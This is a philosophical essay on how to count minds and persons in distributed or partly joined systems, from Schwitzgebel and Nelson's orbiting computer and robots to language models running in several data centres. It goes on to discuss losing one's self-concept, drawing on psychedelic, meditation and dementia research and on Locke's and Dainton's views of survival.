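Schwitzgebel and Nelson's 2023 paper develops their example of the orbiting computer and its two hundred robots, modelled on Ann Leckie's science-fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*. They call the computer Aleph. The robots, named A1 to J20, work on the planet below in ten platoons of twenty, and satellites keep them in constant contact with Aleph. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that computers can have humanlike consciousness and that it depends on how a system processes information.

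If the robots only send camera and microphone signals to Aleph, which does all the thinking, there is one mind with many sense organs. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only relays messages, there are 200 minds. If Aleph and the robots all think, and each has to interpret the others' sparse messages before acting on them, there are 201. If the messages are so fast and detailed that it hardly matters whether a piece of thinking happens in a robot or in Aleph, there is one mind spread over 201 places. The ancillary mind falls between the last two cases.

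Aleph's height matters if the parts of one experience must exchange signals within about 50 milliseconds. From 500 kilometres up, a signal takes about 3 milliseconds to reach a robot and return. From the orbit used by many television satellites, nearly 36,000 kilometres up, the round trip takes about 240 milliseconds. At that height the whole system would have to run more slowly to form a single moment of experience.

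Suppose platoon A looks at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen robots estimate that 50 per cent of the flowers are blue, and four estimate 70 per cent. Aleph could adopt the majority's figure, average the twenty estimates (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54 per cent), or keep both figures, with 80 per cent confidence in the first and 20 per cent in the second. If Aleph settles on 50 per cent and sends this to everyone, the nine platoons that have never seen the field learn something new, and sixteen robots in platoon A have their estimate confirmed. The four dissenters might drop their estimate or compromise on 60 per cent.

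Plans for action can also come from both A1 and Aleph. Suppose A1 plans to pick flower 1 while Aleph sends it a plan to pick flower 2. If each plan has a strength, say 3.4 for A1's and 2.6 for Aleph's, A1 follows the stronger one, wherever it came from. The system might instead compare rankings. If A1 ranks the flowers 1, 3, 4, 2 and Aleph ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1, A1 may pick flower 3, which both rank second.

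None of these procedures settles how many minds there are. A committee can average its members' estimates, and a single brain also combines conflicting signals from different senses. Disagreement doesn't settle it either, since one person can be torn between two plans. Schwitzgebel and Nelson admit that they keep slipping into describing the system as separate minds in conversation or as subsystems of one mind, and they ask readers to resist both pictures.

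Without an answer, it is unclear whether destroying the system kills one person or 201, and whether a promise by A3 binds only A3 or the whole system. If A3 jumps into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, this may be suicide at another's command or something more like sacrificing a limb. When Aleph checks A3's estimate, it is introspecting if the two are one mind and communicating if they are separate minds. The same applies when one of Ana's groups consults the other's memories over a fast but narrow link.

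### A graded series of connections

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that some of these questions have no definite answer. They start with a version of the system that clearly contains 201 minds and imagine engineers adding connections a little at a time until it clearly contains one. Either a single added connection turns 201 minds into one, or some versions in between have no definite number of minds. They think the second is far more plausible. The system could definitely contain at least one person without containing any definite number of them, whereas when a person slowly dies, the uncertainty may be about whether anyone is there.

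This series resembles Chalmers's gradual replacement of neurons, which he used to argue that experience stays the same throughout. Here, though, both sides agree that the number of minds changes from one end to the other, so they have to explain how.

One response is the Body View, which gives 201 persons regardless of the wiring. Schwitzgebel and Nelson set it aside, and it would not guarantee a whole number of persons, since two bodies can be partly joined.

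Another response is that one more connection might suddenly tip the robots into a completely different way of working, just as steadily cooling water suddenly freezes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that some systems might behave like this, but see no reason to think that every possible design would, or that the jump would always come exactly where 201 persons become one. Even freezing isn't perfectly sharp when examined closely enough.

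The best evidence for sudden change comes from global workspace theory. In neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version, information either "ignites", becoming available to all the brain's other processes at once, or does not. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel accepts that borderline cases may be rare in human brains, just as a basketball is rarely halfway through the hoop. But he points out that engineers could build a machine with several partly overlapping workspaces, each available to only some of its processes.

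Bennett's simulation of a mind near its maximum size suggests another way to keep the number of minds definite. Each moment in his model either succeeded or failed as a whole, so a system near the limit would be one mind at some moments and several at others. But Bennett assumed this all-or-nothing pattern, so the simulation is no evidence that real unity works this way.

The remaining response is what Schwitzgebel and Nelson call Discrete Phenomenal Realism. On this view there is always a definite number of streams of experience, even when everything else about the system changes smoothly. Of two versions that differ by a single connection and give almost identical reports, one might contain 201 streams and the other only one. When the engineers add the decisive connection, no robot notices or reports any change. The view separates consciousness from psychology to a surprising degree, but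 it is not contradictory. It will seem least strange to someone who already thinks that experience is more than information processing.

### Two robots and one shared box

Nelson devised a further case to challenge this view. Two robots, A and B, do most of their thinking in a box that hovers between them. Fast links connect the box to each robot as closely as the parts of an ordinary mind are connected to each other. The box produces three experiences, β, γ and δ. A's own processors produce α, and B's produce a different experience, ε. So A has α, β, γ and δ, while B has β, γ, δ and ε.

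Someone who thinks there are definitely two minds here has to explain how those minds are related to the experiences from the box. One option is that A and B share a single β. Unity is then not transitive, because A has α together with β and B has β together with ε, but nobody has α together with ε. The other option is that A has one β and B has another exactly like it. The box then produces two experiences where it would have produced one if the engineers had connected it only to A.

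A switch that turns off α and ε makes both options harder to defend, because the robots' experiences are then exactly alike. If A and B become one mind when someone flips it, a small change in experience can make a large difference to the number of minds. Suppose 200 robots each have the same 999,999 experiences from the box and one of their own, such as a faint circle at the edge of vision. Flipping the switch could turn 200 minds into one and back again. If A and B remain two minds, it is hard to say what makes them two, since they have exactly the same experiences from the same processors.

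Schwitzgebel (2023) presented the case in a blog post, *Mostly Overlapping Minds*, and one reader saw no difficulty in it. On the reader's view, each mind is a single whole representation, and the two wholes happen to share most of their physical basis. Shutting down A's private part would leave B's experience complete, and shutting down the box would end both. This describes the original case well, but it leaves unclear how many wholes remain once the switch has removed the only difference between them.

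Looking inward would not help the robots decide whether they share one β or have one each. Hurley makes this point in *Unity and Objectivity* (1994), using the psychologist Justine Sergent's experiments on split-brain patients. Sergent showed one number to each hemisphere. Patients could not say whether the two numbers were the same, but easily indicated which was higher. Sergent drew conclusions only about information, so Hurley imagines a patient for whom the information is also conscious.

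This patient sees a 6 on the left and a 7 on the right. The patient never experiences the 6 and the 7 together, but experiences each together with an awareness that the right-hand number is higher. Either there is one awareness of the comparison, unified with both experiences, or there are two copies in separate streams. Both cases would seem the same to the patient, so any fact about which is true must depend on something else, such as the physical basis of the experiences. Hurley leaves open that there may be no such fact. Similarly, Ana's groups could each report the same memory at the same moment, and neither could tell by introspection whether the two groups were sharing one experience or having two.

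### Subjects that do not come in whole numbers

The argument so far concerns minds and persons. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) apply it to conscious subjects, by which they mean bundles of unified experiences. They chose this sense because people are most inclined to think the number of such subjects must be definite.

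Most of the leading theories of consciousness appeal to something that comes in degrees. On global workspace theory, for example, information is conscious if it is widely available. But a system might make information available to 85 per cent of its processes, or make some information available to one cluster of processes and some to another. The theory gives no exact point at which one workspace becomes two. According to higher-order theories, an experience is conscious if the system represents itself as having it, and two partly connected systems might represent overlapping sets of experiences.

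Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish two ways in which the number of subjects could fail to be whole. It is *indeterminate* if there is no definite answer, so that a system is neither definitely one subject nor definitely two. It is *intermediate* if it is definite but not a whole number. Suppose a workspace of size 1,000 gave no subject, a workspace of size 2,000 gave one subject, and sizes in between gave exact fractions. A workspace of size 1,500 might then be half a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson do not endorse fractional subjects, and say only that they have never seen a well-developed naturalistic argument against them.

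Giving a single number would be misleading for a system that falls between one subject and 201. Calling the ancillary mind 101 subjects would make it sound like a crowd of 101 people. It has been compared to a sky full of clouds. People can sometimes count the clouds, but mapping how they clump together often describes the sky better.

Unity might be incomplete in two ways. Two experiences could be unified only to some degree, or it could be indeterminate whether they are unified. Alternatively, every pair could be definitely unified or definitely not, but in an overlapping pattern like that of the two robots. In a case called Tiny Overlap, two aliens each have a million experiences of their own and share only the faint sound of a distant motor, so they look like two subjects. In Massive Overlap, they share a million experiences, and the only others are of a green dot and a red dot, which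 are unified with everything except each other, so the aliens look like one slightly disunited subject. If the aliens' brains gradually fuse, the first case turns into the second, and at some point along the way neither description is clearly right.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that overlapping patterns can still be counted in whole numbers. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are definitely two sets, although they share most of their members. Removing the 1 from the first and the 4 from the second leaves only one set. This result is not puzzling, which weakens the earlier objection about the prankster. If a mind is simply a collection of unified experiences, removing the only difference between two such collections should leave one.

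This way of counting gives unusable results. In Massive Overlap, it gives two subjects because of a pair of coloured dots. The count can also become enormous. Suppose twenty experiences are arranged in ten pairs, and any two experiences are unified unless they belong to the same pair. Then 180 of the 190 possible combinations of two experiences are unified, so the system is very nearly one mind. But each largest possible bundle of unified experiences contains one from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bundles and therefore 1,024 subjects.

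Lockwood (1994), in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, suggests a different criterion. A consciousness is *weakly unified* if every two of its experiences are linked by a chain in which each experience is unified with the next. Counting by chains gives one subject in Massive Overlap and in the example with ten pairs. But it also gives one in Tiny Overlap, where two aliens with a million private experiences each would be a single subject because both hear the same motor. Both rules always give a whole number, provided it is definite which experiences are unified, but they give implausible counts at opposite ends of the series.

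Lockwood arrived at this idea by imagining surgeons cutting his corpus callosum one fibre at a time. He thought that one consciousness might become two as the operation removed links between particular experiences one by one. But he doubted whether the idea made sense, because he could not imagine what a partly unified consciousness would be like, unless it was "like being my own absent-minded self, only more so".

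### Whether anyone can conceive of it

Lockwood's difficulty underlies the main objection to subjects that don't come in whole numbers. Suppose Marcel sips warm tea, tastes a cake and remembers his childhood. We can imagine him having the warmth and the taste together, or two people having one each, but nothing in between. If we try to imagine the two as half unified, we picture the warmth with a fainter taste, and those are still fully unified. Fractions of a subject are just as hard to imagine. If we remove Marcel's experiences one by one, a single dim memory is still an experience, and when it goes there is nothing left.

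Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand contradicts itself, because it asks us to bring together, in one unified act of imagination, experiences that are not fully unified. Nobody expects to imagine having Marcel's taste of cake together with someone else's hearing of a sonata, because no one has both. We should not be surprised that we also fail to imagine having two experiences together when they are only partly joined. A creature with partly connected tentacles might use a partly joined imagination to think about its own partly joined experiences.

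If partly joined experiences were possible, we would still be unable to imagine them in the ordinary way, so our failure to imagine them is little evidence that they are impossible. But this reply gives no reason to believe in them. That has to come from the graded series and from the theories of consciousness that make the series plausible.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson also discuss another objection, which applies only to indeterminate unity. If phenomenal unity is a fundamental feature of reality, and nothing fundamental can be vague, then unity cannot be vague. Someone who accepts both premises could still allow exact degrees of unity, or the overlapping pattern of the two robots. Anyone who thinks unity depends on a brain's complex workings will reject the first premise.

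### The case for whole numbers

Bayne and Chalmers give the best-known defence of the thesis that a subject's experiences at one time are necessarily unified. They find it difficult or impossible to imagine a subject having two simultaneous experiences without a joint experience of both. They treat this as a reason to accept the thesis but not as proof, since some possible situations may be impossible to imagine, and they are not certain the thesis is true.

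Bayne and Chalmers make a stronger case when they respond to the evidence against unity. In an experiment by George Sperling, participants saw three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second. When a tone then indicated which row to report, they could name on average 3.3 of its four letters. When asked for the whole display, they could name only 4.5 of the twelve. So they seem to have had access to any one row but not to all three together. Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to conclude that the participants' visual experience was divided. The participants may have had one experience of the whole display and been able to report only part of it at a time.

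A defender of unity could say the same about Ana's groups. If nobody can report what the two groups are seeing together, access unity has failed, but phenomenal unity may not have. There could still be one mind at stage 4, though this doesn't show that there is. But if experiences can be unified without affecting what a system can do or report, it is very hard to find evidence that two separate people are not having a joint experience.

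Bayne and Chalmers use the thesis that consciousness is necessarily unified to test theories of consciousness. On one theory, an experience is conscious only if the subject has a thought about having it. A person could think "I am in pain" and think "I am hearing a bell" without ever thinking "I am in pain and hearing a bell". The theory therefore appears to allow two conscious experiences with no joint experience, which Bayne and Chalmers count against it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson instead start from the view that some such theory is probably true, and conclude that unity can be incomplete. Both sides can accept that many current theories conflict with necessary unity, but they disagree about whether to reject those theories or necessary unity.

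It is unclear how much the thesis rules out. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) argues that every plausible definition of "subject" makes the thesis trivially true. The thesis also seems compatible with the two robots sharing experiences, since A's experiences are all unified with one another and so are B's. It may even allow the number of subjects in a system to be indeterminate, because it requires only that each subject be fully unified, whether we count one subject or two.

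Integrated information theory goes further, because its rule for counting subjects almost always gives a definite whole number. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the greatest Φ is conscious, so two conscious systems never share a part. Suppose that Aleph and each robot would have a Φ of 10 on their own, that no platoon or other grouping has more, and that the Φ of the whole network rises as engineers add links. When the network's Φ passes 10, the number of subjects drops from 201 to one, and the rule gives no answer only if there is an exact tie.

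The theory also implies that the two robots' experiences could not be arranged as Nelson described. Engineers could build the box, but it could belong to only one conscious system, which might be the box alone, the box with one robot's processors, or the box with both robots' processors. This gives a principled reason to call the case impossible, an option that Schwitzgebel and Nelson had set aside for lack of an argument. But under the theory, a tiny structural change can make an arbitrarily large difference to the number of subjects, which Schwitzgebel considers implausible. A defender can reply that the theory starts from the claim that every experience is unified and definite, and that we judge which changes are tiny by watching behaviour, which the theory does not treat as a reliable guide to consciousness. Someone who doubts the starting claim has little reason to accept that the box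 can belong to only one conscious system.

### Language models in distant data centres

Philosophers now ask a similar question about large language models. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which processes would belong to the same mind if these systems had minds. A company runs copies of one model on many machines in different data centres. The first reply in a conversation may come from New York, the next from Texas and a third from California, while each machine also handles other people's conversations. So no single machine or building corresponds to one conversation.

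The model itself is one candidate for the mind, but it is an abstract mathematical function and behaves very differently in different conversations. Beckmann and Butlin find more promise in the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware, because each time the model produces a word it draws on stored results of its earlier processing as well as the transcript. In one model of moderate size, the prediction at the 101st word or word fragment draws on 64,000 separate channels from the 100 earlier positions. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the links between successive steps are too weak to sustain a lasting individual. Chalmers prefers to identify the mind with the whole conversation, even when the company switches to a different model partway through.

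When a conversation moves to another data centre, the new machines usually do not receive the stored results. They rebuild them from the transcript, and the outcome is nearly identical. Beckmann and Butlin allow that either a new instance reconstructs its predecessor's history or one instance continues with periodic reconstruction. The choice between these descriptions is close to the dispute over scan-and-copy. The case differs from Ana's at stage 4 because two conversations with the same model normally exchange nothing while they run. The difficulty is choosing what to count, not deciding how much connection makes two minds one. Beckmann and Butlin also defend candidates for what to count based on the stable characters that models adopt, and they accept that there may be no one way of counting that is right for every purpose.

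### Whether the partly joined being is Ana

If Schechter is right that a split-brain patient has two minds but is one person, the number of minds could be indefinite while the number of persons is definite. But where nothing else, such as a shared body, holds the groups together, an indefinite number of minds probably means an indefinite number of persons.

It might then be *indeterminate* whether the partly joined being is Ana, meaning that the question has no definite answer. Her survival might also be *partial*, meaning that some of what mattered to her about continuing is still there and some has gone. Identity itself cannot be partial, because nothing can be 60 per cent the same individual as Ana.

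Identity and what matters in survival can each occur without the other. On Parfit's account of fission, neither later person is Ana, but little or nothing that matters has been lost. On the animalist's account of severe dementia, the patient is definitely the same individual, but survives only partly in Parfit's sense because many of the psychological connections he cared about have gone.

Whether identity becomes indeterminate at stage 4 depends partly on how Ana got there. Suppose her groups separated completely and later began to rejoin. If a person ends whenever she branches, Ana ended at the split, so the partly joined being is definitely not Ana, even if nobody can say how many persons it contains. On Nozick's theory, a single reunited being might be Ana, but neither of two equally close successors could be. If it is indeterminate whether there is one such being or two, it is also indeterminate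 whether Ana exists.

Suppose the engineers thinned the links but stopped before the groups fully separated. If it is indeterminate whether Ana has branched, even a strict rule that no one survives branching does not settle whether she survives.

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued that identity can never be indeterminate. Call the partly joined being Zed, and suppose it is indeterminate whether Zed is Ana. Zed then has the property of being indeterminately identical with Ana. Ana lacks that property, because she is definitely Ana. By Leibniz's Law, Zed is therefore not Ana, which contradicts the supposition that the matter is indeterminate.

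The usual reply is that the name "Zed" may not pick out one thing. This is plausible in the overlapping cases, where "Zed" could refer to one robot's bundle of experiences, to the other's, or to everything linked by a chain, and we may never have decided which. Each candidate either is or is not Ana. The reply is harder to apply if it is indeterminate whether two experiences are unified, because then the vagueness seems to be in the experiences and not only in our words.

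The theories differ about which of the two they allow.

| Theory | Could it be indeterminate whether the partly joined being is Ana? | Could Ana survive in part? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Yes, if it is unclear whether enough connections remain or whether she has branched | Identity has no degrees, but the connections behind it do |
| Phenomenal continuity | Only if it can be unclear which experiences belong to one stream | Only if unity comes in degrees, since a stream with fewer experiences may still be the whole of her |
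| Phenomenal continuity with integrated information theory's counting rule | Not because of the number of streams, except in an exact tie | No, although she might have fewer experiences |
| Animalism | Yes for a slowly dying organism, but links between devices are irrelevant | An organism that loses parts can still wholly exist |
| Narrative views | Yes, if it is unclear whether one life is still unfolding | Yes, if some strands of the life continue and others stop |
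| Souls without parts | No, though nobody might know the answer | No |
| Anticriterialism | The links alone would not make it so, because they are only evidence | The links alone would not make it so |
| Parfit's reductionism | Yes, and the question is then empty | Yes, because what matters comes in degrees |

The difference affects how Ana should respond if she learns, before the links are thinned, that the partly joined being will suffer. If her survival will be partial, Parfit can advise her to care about that pain in proportion to the connections that will remain, and so less than she would about her own pain tomorrow. If her identity will be indeterminate, this is not a 50 per cent chance that the pain will be hers, because such a chance involves not knowing some fact, and here there is nothing further to know. Johnston would let her extend her full concern to the being because it is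 not definitely someone else. Someone who thinks that only identity justifies such concern, and who rejects Johnston's extension of it, has no advice for her.

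## Losing the concept of oneself

By stage 5 Ana has both divided and lost her self-concept. To isolate the effect of losing her self-concept, suppose at first that she never divided, and that her devices are in one place and run at normal speed. Over several years she stops representing herself as anyone, while her seeing, hearing and feeling continue.

### What a self-concept consists of

A being with a full self-concept can do at least five things: tell itself apart from its surroundings, think of itself as "I", remember its own past, expect a future of its own, and fit all this into the story of a life. These abilities are partly independent. A frog that snaps at a fly has to distinguish the fly's movement from its own, but it presumably never thinks "I am hungry". A woman who has forgotten every event in her life can still think "I am hungry". Having a life story is the most demanding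 ability because it draws on most of the others.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière divides self-consciousness more finely, as Day and Zahavi (2026) explain in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*. In his scheme, a person can think of herself as herself, and can also be conscious of a location, a body, bodily actions, mental states and mental actions as her own. Day and Zahavi add a sense of one's place in time, and a sense of being someone in particular, with a history, relationships and values.

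Stage 5 removes the thought "I" and everything that depends on it, but it does not necessarily remove the frog's ability. A group of devices that steers a telescope still has to separate the telescope's movement from the stars' movement, and it can do so without representing itself as an individual that existed yesterday.

### Reports from people who took a psychedelic

Some people report temporarily losing their sense of self on a psychedelic drug, an experience researchers call ego dissolution. Researchers often measure it with the Ego Dissolution Inventory, a questionnaire of eight statements. According to *Evaluation of the peak experience scale as a rapid assessment tool*, participants rate each statement from 0 to 100, and the score is the average. One statement describes the self or ego dissolving, and another describes a feeling of unity with the whole universe, so two people can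 get the same score after quite different experiences. Day and Zahavi also point out that the inventory doesn't define "self" or "ego".

They turned instead to people's own descriptions of taking 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic. They collected 412 anonymous reports from Erowid, an online database, dropped three that contained no first-person description, and added two published accounts, for a total of 411. Day sorted the descriptions into types of change and Zahavi checked the sorting. In 223 reports, about 54 per cent, the writer described some form of ego dissolution. A report can count in more than one row of the table.

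| Change that the writer described | Reports out of 411 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer thinking of oneself as oneself | 23 | 5.6% |
| Thoughts no longer felt like one's own, or under one's control | 9 | 2.2% |
| Losing one's place in space or time | 64 | 15.6% |
| The body no longer felt like one's own, or under one's control | 39 | 9.5% |
| A stronger or wider sense of self | 53 | 12.9% |
| "Radically minimal" self-consciousness | 69 | 16.8% |

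These figures count what people chose to write about, so they don't measure how often each change occurs. The writers were volunteers who took unverified doses, and 100 of them had combined the drug with other drugs. The table still supports the idea that the parts can fail separately. One writer had racing thoughts that "weren't really 'my thoughts'", while another lost all feeling of a body and seemed to consist only of thought.

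The last row is the most disputed. Millière and another philosopher, Chris Letheby, had used reports like these as evidence that people can be conscious with no sense of self at all. Both quoted the journalist Michael Pollan, who wrote that everything that told him he existed had gone, yet he remained conscious. He reported the thought that this might be what death felt like, "though there was no longer a thinker to have it". Day and Zahavi read such reports as describing a very thin sense of self whose owner seems unfamiliar. The row's label follows their reading, and someone who agreed with Letheby could label many of the same reports "no self".

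Day and Zahavi give three reasons for caution. First, only one of the writers explained what they meant by words such as "self". Second, many said they could not describe, understand or properly remember what had happened. One recalled it "as a pale fact, not a reality". Third, many reported terror or bliss, which Day and Zahavi find hard to reconcile with the absence of any self. The first two reasons are good, but the third is weaker. A frightened animal may have no self-concept, so terror is compatible with the loss of self-concept that concerns Ana.

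Another problem with relying on these reports is that everyone who wrote one had regained a self-concept and was using it to describe a time when it was missing. A writer who thinks "that happened to me" may add an owner to an experience that seemed to have none, while someone who formed no memory of a sense of self may mistake that gap for a memory of having had no sense of self. The second mistake is a real possibility with these drugs. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*, a review of brain scans, links ego dissolution with weaker connections between the cortex and the medial temporal lobe, a region people need to form memories of events.

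### Meditators who dissolve the boundary on request

Meditators can produce a milder change deliberately, so researchers can record it as it happens. *Decoding the Self* (Röhr, Atad and colleagues, 2025) used magnetic recordings of the brains of 41 meditators with 115 to 24,837 hours of practice. Every minute, the participants switched between keeping a clear sense of where their body ended and the world began and letting go of that boundary, so that their location became vague and they no longer felt that they were directing anything. They also had periods of ordinary rest.

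The researchers trained a computer program to tell the states apart using a few seconds of recording. It did best when it used the variety of patterns in the signal to separate dissolution from rest. It was then right about 64 per cent of the time when trained and tested on the same person, and about 57 per cent when tested on new people, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So dissolving the boundary changes brain activity in a way that people partly share, but researchers can't yet learn much from the recordings about what a given meditator is experiencing.

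The review *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* describes interviews in which Nave and colleagues asked 46 meditators about six aspects of the experience, including location, bodily sensation and the first-person perspective. Changes in the sense of agency contributed most to the feeling of dissolution, and changes in location contributed less. The interviews do not independently support the brain recordings, because the 46 meditators are almost certainly the same group from which Röhr's 41 came. The range and average of practice hours are exactly the same in both.

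These meditators lost much less than Ana does. They remembered the instructions, dissolved the boundary when asked and restored it a minute later, so they must have kept the ability to think of themselves as participants with a task. Self-induced trance seems to affect the self-concept a little more. In the study *From the attenuation of self-boundaries to inner peace*, several participants had trouble describing themselves by their usual traits, and their minds wandered less to their own past and future, but they too came out of the trance and answered questions.

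### Amnesia and dementia

Brain damage can permanently remove parts of the self-concept. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a Canadian man known as K.C. could not recall a single event from his life or imagine his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, he said his mind was blank, much as it was when he tried to remember the day before. He still knew facts about himself, could play chess, and went on saying "I". He could even describe his own personality, which the accident had changed, in terms that largely matched his mother's description.

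Dementia can leave a person with an outdated view of herself. The psychologist Stanley Klein and his colleagues asked K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, to rate her own traits. Her ratings were consistent, but they matched her personality before the illness better than the one her family now saw. In the late stages of the disease, some patients no longer recognise themselves in a mirror, and many no longer speak. They still react to pain, touch and music, so it is reasonable to think they have experiences.

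It is much harder to establish whether such patients have lost every thought of themselves. Gottlieb describes a 2006 study in which Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman whom doctors had diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. When they asked her to imagine certain activities, her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did, and they concluded that she was aware of herself and her surroundings. Others dispute that conclusion, but the case is a reason not to infer from a patient's silence that they have no thoughts about themselves.

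The evidence is therefore weakest for the cases most like stage 5. People who lose their sense of self for a few minutes can tell us about it, but they still have the ability to have one, and patients who have permanently lost that ability can't tell us anything. No human case yet establishes that someone has gone on having experiences with no self-concept at all, although late dementia makes it likely. In Ana's case, we can suppose that this happens.

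### Locke's person

Locke called "person" a forensic term, used to assign actions to those who must answer for them. He held that a person has reason and reflection and can "consider itself as itself". Nothing at stage 5 can do that, so on his account the person Ana no longer exists.

The word "can" matters here because a sleeper isn't considering herself as herself but could do so on waking, and a meditator could do so in a minute. If Ana's devices still stored her memories and would rebuild her self-concept when someone asked her name, Locke could say that the person was still there. At stage 5, however, the ability to consider oneself as oneself is also gone.

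Ana could have stopped being a person without ceasing to exist, unless anything that is a person must be one for as long as it exists, a view called *person essentialism*. Combined with Locke's definition of a person, this view also implies that none of us was ever an embryo.

Olson and Witt argue in *Against Person Essentialism* that person essentialism is also incompatible with every familiar theory on which people persist through psychological continuity. The undivided Ana illustrates how the two could conflict. Her devices may keep thousands of her beliefs, skills and preferences after the thought "I" has gone. If that much continuity is enough for survival, Ana still exists, but person essentialism implies that she can't. A defender of psychological continuity has to either require continuity of self-consciousness in particular or accept that Ana can stop being a person and still exist.

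Cleeveley (2024) takes a position between bare experience and Locke's definition. On this view, a person needs a consciousness organised into a single coherent viewpoint on the world, and survives as long as that first-person perspective does. The telescope-steering Ana may pass this test if "first-person" means only that she perceives a scene from somewhere, but she fails if it means that she can think of the viewpoint as hers.

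### Following the stream of experience

Dainton and Bayne hold that a person's continued existence does not depend on having a self-concept. They begin with a puzzle from Bernard Williams. If scientists tell you that you and another person will exchange memories and characters, it seems natural to describe this as exchanging bodies. If they tell you instead that they will replace your memories with someone else's and then torture you tomorrow, you still seem to have reason to be afraid. Yet the scientists may be describing the same operation on your brain in both cases.

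Dainton and Bayne's solution depends on two imaginary machines, which Gottlieb describes. One transfers a person's memories, beliefs and character from one brain to another. The other diverts the stream of consciousness into another brain and changes nothing else. Suppose scientists use both machines on you and a man called Smith. Your experience continues in Smith's brain, together with your memories, and Dainton and Bayne say that you have moved there. If the scientists use only the first machine, your experience continues in your own brain, which now contains Smith's memories, and Dainton and Bayne say that you have stayed where you were. Williams's two descriptions conflict because people imagine the stream moving in the first and staying in the second.

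Dainton and Bayne conclude that you go wherever your stream of consciousness goes. Conversely, if you lost all capacity for experience while your body carried on talking and working as before, you would no longer exist. This view also fits a common attitude to dementia. People who fear the disease worry about what will happen to them in its last stages, and they want the nursing home to treat them kindly. If survival required memories and plans, the patient would be somebody else, and they would be worrying about another person.

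Duncan defends the same view without relying on imaginary cases. He asks you to think "2 + 2 = 4". You can be certain that you are the one thinking it. The thought takes time, if only a few milliseconds, so you can also be certain that you lasted from its beginning to its end. The same holds for the next few milliseconds, and identity is transitive. He concludes that an unbroken stream of normal consciousness is enough for you to persist, even if aliens destroy most of your body or erase your memories during the thought.

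The possibility of copying weakens this argument. Suppose engineers copy the state of Ana's devices halfway through the thought, and the copy finishes it. The copy would be just as certain that it had thought the first "2", and it would be wrong. Duncan replies to such worries that anyone who seems to be thinking a thought is thinking it. That is plausible for the part of a thought one is having now, but less plausible for the part that is already over.

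The argument is also harder to apply at stage 5. It starts from a thinker who can be certain that a thought is hers, but Ana can no longer be certain of this. Duncan's premise covers only "normal (i.e., unimpaired)" consciousness, and a stream without a self-concept may count as impaired. One could extend the result by adding the reasonable assumption that the same kind of continuity must have the same effect whether or not anyone is there to notice it.

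Barry Dainton takes the view furthest towards stage 5. In *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves*, Dainton (2015) recalls David Hume's suggestion that we imagine a mind "below the life of an oyster", with a single perception such as thirst, and says that such minds may well be logically possible. William Uzgalis (2008), reviewing Dainton's *The Phenomenal Self*, reports that the book also defends consciousness without self-consciousness, in beings that cannot reason or form intentions. On this view the undivided Ana survives stage 5, and would survive losing much more.

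### Sleep and separate streams

A stream of experience presumably stops in dreamless sleep, so if a person were only an unbroken stream, each of us would last a day at most. Galen Strawson accepts an even shorter span. He thinks our streams are much shorter than we suppose, and holds that a subject lasts only a fraction of a second. Johan Gustafsson has suggested instead that the last experience before sleep may flow directly into the first one after it, though the evidence for this is a handful of people's impressions on waking.

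Dainton himself holds that a subject is a system of *capacities* for experience, which can exist unused. At any one time, two capacities belong to the same subject if they could contribute to the same unified stream. Over time, they belong to the same subject if they would have produced an unbroken stream had they been active throughout. He compares this with the electrified rail of an underground railway, which can carry a continuous voltage between two stations whether it is one long piece or many short ones laid end to end.

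Uzgalis objects that many people have the same range of possible experiences, so the range can't identify which sleeper is which. Defining a subject by which experiences could join a single stream of consciousness partly answers this. Two sleepers may have similar capacities, but waking both would produce two streams. However, this answer relies on physical connections inside each brain. Dainton rejects the causal links that psychological theories rely on, so Uzgalis doubts that he can appeal to causes here.

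A capacity for consciousness that persists through dreamless sleep is also a less convincing sign of survival than an unbroken stream of waking experience. Suppose engineers replace all Ana's memories while she is listening to a long note on a cello, without interrupting her experience of the sound. She seems to survive, because she seems to be still listening. If they make the same change while she is in dreamless sleep, her survival seems less clear. Yet it would be odd if falling asleep at the wrong moment could end someone's life. Either we are wrong to think that she survives in the first case, or we are wrong to doubt it in the second.

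Damage makes it even harder to say what counts as having the capacity for consciousness. Suppose a fault scrambles some of Ana's connections overnight, so that for an hour nothing could make her conscious. Dainton and Bayne allow survival if a system will regain its capacity when left to itself. Ana therefore survives if her devices repair the fault automatically, but not if an engineer has to make the same repair, even though someone wakes at the same time with the same connections in both cases. It seems implausible that her survival depends on who does the repair. Counting any repairable system as having the capacity avoids this problem, but sets no clear limit on how much damage she could survive.

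In ordinary life these doubts rarely matter, because memories and plans also connect the evening with the morning. At stage 5 those links are gone, and personal identity has to depend on the capacity for experience alone.

Restoring Ana's division raises another difficulty. Tim Bayne and Mark Johnston have each objected that if a subject is whatever produces experience, one subject might produce several streams at once, but surely a subject has only one stream at a time. Dainton replies that the one-stream claim is true in one sense and false in another, so a subject with several streams is not absurd. According to Uzgalis, Dainton's book handles division by analogy with time travel. A traveller who goes back and shakes hands with her younger self is one person with two streams of experience that day.

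The analogy fits Ana's groups poorly. The younger traveller's stream eventually leads into the older one's, so by the traveller's own reckoning they come one after the other. The streams in the groups near the Sun and near Proxima Centauri share a source, but neither leads into the other. Dainton also says that wholly isolated capacities, each producing a separate stream, would be distinct subjects. By that standard the groups are several subjects, each of which continues Ana's stream as well as the others do. The problem of division returns, and the phenomenal view by itself gives no basis for choosing between them. Losing the self-concept removes one complication, since none of the groups now claims to be her.

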